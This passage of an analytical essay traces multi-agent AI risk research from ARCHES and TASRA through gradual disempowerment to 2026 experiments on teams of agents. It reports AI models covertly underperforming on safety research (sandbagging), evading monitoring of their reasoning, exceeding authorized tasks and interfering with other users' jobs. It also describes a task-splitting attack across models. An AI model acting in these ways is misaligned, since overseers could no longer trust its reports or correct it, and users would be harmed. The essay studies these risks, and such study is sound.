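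The two agendas also have different criteria for success. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a human and a machine that should serve that human, and leave it largely outside their field. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems among several parties whose preferences all count. This is close to the difference between single/single and multi/multi delegation. But cooperative AI takes those preferences as given and aims to raise the parties' joint welfare, whereas Critch and Krueger are concerned with whether humanity survives. A deal that benefits two firms can therefore meet the goal of cooperative AI even if it increases the risk of extinction.

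### TASRA's decision tree

The descent is much clearer in *TASRA*, a "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI" that Critch wrote three years later with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley (Critch and Russell, 2023). Critch and Russell borrow a method from safety engineers, who list every way a system could fail by asking a chain of yes-or-no questions. They start by assuming that AI has harmed a whole society, then ask who was accountable. As in ARCHES, most of the questions concern what the AI's creators expected and intended.

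| Question | TASRA's risk type | Closest type in ARCHES |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | If not, Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Uncoordinated development |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | If not, Type 2: bigger than expected | Unrecognized prepotence |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | If not, Type 3: worse than expected | Unrecognized misalignment |
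| Did they intend to harm anyone? | If not, Type 4: willful indifference | Voluntary deployment |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | If not, Type 5: criminal weaponization; if so, Type 6: state weaponization | Voluntary deployment |

ARCHES's category of involuntary deployment has no branch of its own in TASRA's tree, where a leak from a laboratory falls under Type 2. TASRA splits voluntary deployment into three types, which makes the tree more useful for policy because the remedies differ. Critch and Russell want audits of indifferent companies and AI systems that auditors can understand. They propose cryptographic methods that would stop criminals from stripping the safety checks out of a stolen program. They also suggest AI tools that help states negotiate peace.

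A larger change is that TASRA's tree also covers harms such as misinformation and injustice, while the ARCHES tree covers only AI that humanity could not survive. Critch and Russell include these harms partly because they think such harms weaken humanity's ability to survive. TASRA does not use the concept of prepotence, and it leaves out a second group of risks in ARCHES, four hazardous social conditions: unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and damage to public discussion of existential safety.

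A classification that covers every case is easy to make. As Critch and Russell point out, one could sort all harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their tree is useful only if it reveals dangers or remedies that people would otherwise miss, as some of the short stories that accompany it do. In one story for Type 2, a chatbot that advises people about stress does well in a trial, then becomes so popular that whole groups of friends get the same advice and quit their jobs together. The trial could not have revealed this because it had recruited people one at a time. Critch and Russell conclude that a system should behave differently depending on how many copies of it are running, since advising one person to have lunch in Central Park is harmless, but a million copies giving the same advice will fill the park.

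In another story, governments use software to mediate their disputes, and the software learns to increase its own use. It settles small quarrels to everyone's satisfaction while making agreements between governments so complicated that the governments cannot manage them without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. The story bears directly on cooperative AI because Dafoe and colleagues hoped that AI could act as a trustworthy mediator. It is a plausible account of how such a mediator might fail while its users remain pleased with it.

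Critch and Russell still see a role for mediation, and propose an experiment in which Alice knows the goal of a video game but has no controls, while Bob has the controls but does not know the goal. Alice can write to Bob, which loses points, or choose without penalty among messages that an AI assistant suggests. The team's score is Bob's result minus the penalty for Alice's writing, so the assistant does well only by passing on what Alice knows. In a later version, Alice and Bob would have separate goals and the assistant would help them make agreements. This is close to a research problem in cooperative AI, although Critch and Russell do not cite Dafoe's agenda.

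They do not cite ARCHES either. The evidence that TASRA descends from ARCHES is in its content: its tree has similar questions in a similar order, and its discussion of Type 3 uses the terms single/single, multi/single and multi/multi delegation. The definition of Type 1 cites only Zwetsloot and Dafoe, so the part of TASRA that deals most directly with interaction also draws on another source. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many earlier classifications of AI risk, in turn includes TASRA.

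### The Production Web in TASRA

The Production Web is now the main example of Type 1. Critch and Russell lead up to it with a smaller story about an algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom cannot find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and the arrests confirm its predictions. A whole class of people loses its place in society, though no one intended this. Critch and Russell then ask how everyone could lose their place in the same way.

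TASRA describes a group of automated industries that supply one another with everything they need. It compares them to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and may poison swimmers as a side effect. To show why people might not simply switch such an economy off, it cites the oil industry, which humans built and now find hard to regulate, and ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and have to protect the trees.

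The plot mostly follows Critch's 2021 version, but the ending is less certain. Humanity has to decide when and how to stop the companies by force. At best this brings decades of hardship and possibly famine, and at worst people die out before they can organize a defense. A four-step summary of how competition moves control from people to machines replaces the term RAAP.

Christiano and Kosoy had objected to the earlier version, arguing that companies that let their owners suffocate are simply misaligned. TASRA does not answer this objection, and its companies still pursue opaque goals learned by imitating business leaders. But its classification does not depend on the answer, because it is based on accountability. The case belongs under Type 1 because no single institution was responsible for the whole, whether or not each company's software was faulty. This helps regulators who want to know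 where to look more than it helps researchers deciding whether to work on single systems or on their interaction.

Critch and Russell are more specific about remedies than Critch was in 2021. They want regulators to test and classify algorithms, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with food and drugs, and they want companies to report how much computing power they use. Auditing companies one by one would miss a harm that none of them caused alone, so Critch and Russell also want at least one institution to watch the "algorithmic economy" as a whole and check whether people could still shut it down.

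### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a related paper that Krueger co-wrote, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and one that needs human soldiers has to avoid provoking them too far. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and replaced human police, every government might come to depend as little on its citizens as oil states do.

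This seriously challenges Shah's expectation that existing institutions would handle dangers from interaction, because it suggests that those institutions would weaken at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with redistribution. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This could happen even if each AI system follows its instructions, so the argument does not require the opaque goals of the Production Web. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but those states still employ human officials and soldiers, and nobody has yet observed a state that does not.

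Kulveit and colleagues cite ARCHES for its advice to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting, and write that one of TASRA's categories "matches ours". They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. In 2021 Critch had put the chance of a similar outcome at 10% or more. Unlike ARCHES, Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. They draw on several older sources, including a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about automated corporations that trade among themselves. Critch's 2021 post cites the same essay, so the Production Web's idea of such corporations is older than ARCHES.

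By August 2026, such scenarios were common enough to attract a critique. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats gradual disempowerment as a new class of existential risk scenario. It examines the version by Kulveit and colleagues and finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument for gradual disempowerment does depend on this assumption, because if progress stopped while companies and governments still needed human workers, people would keep much of the leverage they stand to lose.

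## The 2025 report on multi-agent risks and the evidence since

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with 44 authors that classifies the ways groups of AI agents can cause harm. An agent here is an AI system that can pursue a goal with some independence. The report covers only multi-agent risk, meaning harm that arises from the interaction of several AI systems and need not be traceable to a fault in any one of them. It leaves out dangers that a single system would pose in much the same way, including the alignment problem.

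### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same objective and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none, so it includes both overfishing and war. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers who should compete jointly keep prices high.

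*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that miscoordination will become less common as AI improves, because agents that communicate well can work together more easily. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since more capable agents can also be better at extortion or at hiding deals with each other.

The report then describes seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Example in the report |
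|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not, and may gain by hiding them | A trading agent trained to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole network | One doctored image can spread harmful instructions among up to a million agents |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favor bad traits | Over several generations of GPT-4 agents that inherited successful strategies, cooperation declined |
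| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | The flash crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot take back | Weapons that retaliate automatically |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Several agents each perform one harmless step in making a dangerous chemical |
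| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new methods of attack and new targets | An attacker splits a task between a capable, cautious model and a weaker, less restricted one |

In the study behind the last example, single models wrote the vulnerable code an attacker wanted less than 3% of the time, while a pair of models wrote it 43% of the time, so testing each model alone would have missed most of this danger.

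### The case studies

Some of the report's examples are new experiments. In one, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they had it move left. The two copies then drove on a simulated two-lane road as an ambulance approached from behind, with no chance to agree on a side. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations because each followed the rules it had learned, while a pair of untrained copies blocked it in 2 of 40. The case is artificial, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, and one message between the cars would probably have solved the problem.

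Another experiment is less convincing. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and answered ten factual questions about the original after each rewrite. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. But one system rewriting its own work eight times would presumably lose the same facts, so this probably isn't a multi-agent risk by the report's own standard. The drop in accuracy could also reflect details that the rewrites left out rather than details they got wrong.

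The best evidence comes from German gas stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 9% across all markets with some competition, and by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms probably learned not to undercut one another, so each served its owner well at drivers' expense. ARCHES predicted that this could happen when single/single delegation succeeds, although the harm here was only a higher fuel bill, and the algorithms were far simpler than today's agents.

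### What the report owes to ARCHES

Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES three times. Two of the citations support the claim that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent disaster. Both times they cite it alongside other works, including a 2019 paper by David Manheim and, the first time, the 2020 agenda on cooperative AI. They call Manheim's paper, which predates ARCHES, the report most similar to their own. In the third citation, they group ARCHES with TASRA and praise the two papers' "illuminating vignettes of possible catastrophes". They cite TASRA once more, on the eventual loss of control over AI. The reference list has no entry for Critch's 2021 post on RAAPs, although the report's discussion of selection pressures overlaps with it.

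The authorship also suggests that the report grew out of cooperative AI. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson had helped to write the 2020 agenda, and Jesse Clifton, one of the organizers, had written an agenda on conflict between AI systems. Neither Critch nor Krueger is an author. ARCHES is therefore one of several sources the report acknowledges, and the report would probably have been written without it.

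Both works hold that a safe world needs more than safe individual systems. They differ most in the harms they consider. ARCHES deals with extinction, while Hammond and colleagues begin with cases as small as an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They say they want "more concrete examples at a more modest scale" than Critch and his co-authors gave. Such examples make their claims much easier to test, but leave open whether the mechanisms behind high fuel prices could ever cause extinction.

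Including collusion improves on the 2020 agenda, which mostly treated cooperation as good. But collusion usually means a secret arrangement, so it does not quite cover Critch's Production Web, where the firms trade openly.

### Teams that serve one user

By late 2026, researchers could test whether aligned agents stay aligned in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, and each programmer wrote part of a program.

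One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

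Teams built from Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will do on a new task from how the model behaves alone or how a team did on another task. The sepsis result is also evidence against the expectation that greater ability will solve miscoordination.

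Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they saw that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or passed it on. Across the five models, a single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than a team's. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Another Claude model judged these behaviors from the transcripts. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it knew how each run had ended, which might have biased its judgment. On the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

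Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work.

By the study's own measure, these agents were individually well aligned, because the same model made the safer choice when it worked alone. The result is therefore evidence that alignment can fail to carry over from one agent to a group. But Christiano or Kosoy could reply that an agent that sees patients being missed and says nothing is itself misaligned. Srinivasan and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, pointing out that people often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since one that exceeds its instructions can also be dangerous.

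The study provides weaker support for the priority Critch wanted. In ARCHES's terms, its setup is single/multi delegation, because the whole team works for one user. That user can easily appoint a safety lead and has a strong reason to do so.

### Agents that serve different users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a setup much closer to multi/multi delegation. They gave each user a separate agent and compared the group with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In every setting, the users needed something that could not fully satisfy them all.

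In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a limited overnight computing budget. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, measured by the value of the jobs it finished. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they could not. Larger groups did worse partly because many agents never acted. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

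Communication between agents did not reliably prevent failures. When agents tried to book urgent patients into a full clinic, teams running on Opus 5 succeeded about 70% of the time with direct messaging and 81% without it. The teams without it could still read shared patient notes. In another setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one person had a special request, sometimes for medical reasons. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

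It is harder to call these agents well aligned. In the shared-budget setting, the OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, agents on Opus 5 made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs. An agent that never starts its user's jobs also fails that user, whatever the other agents do. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that interfering with jobs or making unsupported claims caused the poor results, and runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The judgments of consent and truthfulness also came from a Claude model, and nobody checked them against human judgments.

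The remedies are more informative than the size of the gaps. At the clinic, better instructions to each agent raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95%, well above the coordinator's 84%, which supports working on single systems. For the group bookings, the remedy was a rule built into the ordering platform that stopped agents from checking out until they had read their messages. When the researchers repeated the failed Opus 5 runs, 73% succeeded with this rule, compared with about 46% without it. The rule worked without making any agent better aligned, but it depended on the platform having an owner, and agents that meet on the open internet may have no such owner.

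The comparison also mixes two causes, because the coordinator both serves all the users and sees all their requests at once. Some of its advantage may come from having the information in one place rather than from the absence of conflicting interests.

A cleaner test of interaction would keep the agents' individual behavior the same and change only how they are grouped. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes close. Nine agents each chose where to send a request, and a group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to place A and at least two to place B. The researchers showed agents random numbers, either the same number for the whole group or a different one for each member, and used the same set of prompts in both conditions. About 160 of 216 requests went to A in each condition, but when members saw different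 numbers, the choices within groups were mixed enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job.

Similar agents can also make the same mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), more than half of the 240 human participants had average travel times under 60 minutes, but no agent did. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone. But when most of the group were agents, the agents bore higher costs than the people, so someone who delegates a trip to an agent might be worse off even as traffic improves. These are small effects in simple games, but they arise without any agent disobeying its user.

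### Whether commercial pressure is enough

The case for working on many agents also rests on Critch's premise that companies will pay for single/single alignment anyway. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this premise some support. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, and while both companies were preparing to go public. On a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorized task, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

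In September, OpenAI went further and shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned release. Reuters attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Critch's premise predicts this behavior, because a model that deceives its users or strays from its task is a bad product. Critch had said in 2021 that he would reconsider his advice to researchers if large technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want, but OpenAI is clearly still trying.

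The shelved model is also evidence for Krueger's side, because a company with a great deal of money and a strong motive tried to meet its own standards and still trained a model that failed them. It is also unclear whether the company shelved the model because of customers, since a company about to face investors and regulators has other motives for caution.

The November case is more worrying. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work when a programming task was described as safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items, versus about 16% when the same kind of work was described as making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. Commercial pressure works on faults that buyers can see, but few paying customers do safety research, so ordinary complaints would have been unlikely to reveal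 this one. OpenAI found it because it uses the model for such research itself, and to its credit, it published the result. OpenAI also found that models of the Astra class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial testing, even though Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. If models get better at hiding faults, market pressure will become a weaker reason to leave alignment to companies.

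### Critch's forecasts and official interest

In 2021 Critch predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would keep neglecting many-agent problems for at least three to five years. The early part of that forecast was correct. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues still called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", and wrote that the vast majority of safety research focused on single systems. They had an interest in saying so, since the foundation behind the report funds multi-agent research, but the pattern of the research they cite supports their claim.

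The neglect had eased by 2026. *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together* both came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, and other groups have taken up particular risks from the 2025 report. For example, *Colosseum* (2026), which cites the report, is about detecting collusion among agents. These examples show that money and interest exist, but not that the field has caught up with work on single systems. Cost is one obstacle. A single run of the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to release takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) with Opus 5 teams, and most researchers cannot afford many such runs.

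Anthropic's support also complicates Critch's argument. Companies now sell teams of agents, so they have a commercial reason to make those teams safe, although this incentive is much weaker when the agents belong to different companies.

Critch also forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would no longer be neglected by 2030, which is four years away. He expected companies to use the field to deploy fleets of machines, and such fleets now exist. Paliskara and colleagues note that programming tools now include teams of agents, and that OpenAI used a large number of agents to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. But most research on such teams does not use multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains agents together. The 2026 experiments put already trained language models together and changed their instructions or roles. Hammond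 and colleagues found in 2025 that the field's methods for getting agents to encourage cooperation in one another had not yet transferred to language models. Interest in multi-agent systems could therefore keep growing while multi-agent reinforcement learning remains short of the progress Critch thought the world needed.

Governments have also taken an interest. The 2025 report followed discussions with staff of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report it had paid the Gradient Institute, a research organization, to write. The Australian report's introduction cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, but does not mention ARCHES.

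Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by who can make rules for the agents. Under singular governance, one organization controls all the agents, as in the sepsis experiment. Under federated governance, several organizations accept common rules, such as those of a shared marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public networks that no central authority governs. As a system moves further from one organization's control, that organization can do less on its own to make the system safe.

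This is close to the argument that nobody is responsible for harms from interaction, but it is more practical because Reid and colleagues ask who could act on each risk. Where no existing organization can, they describe the gap for policymakers. They make no policy recommendations, and the publication does not commit the Australian government to any action.
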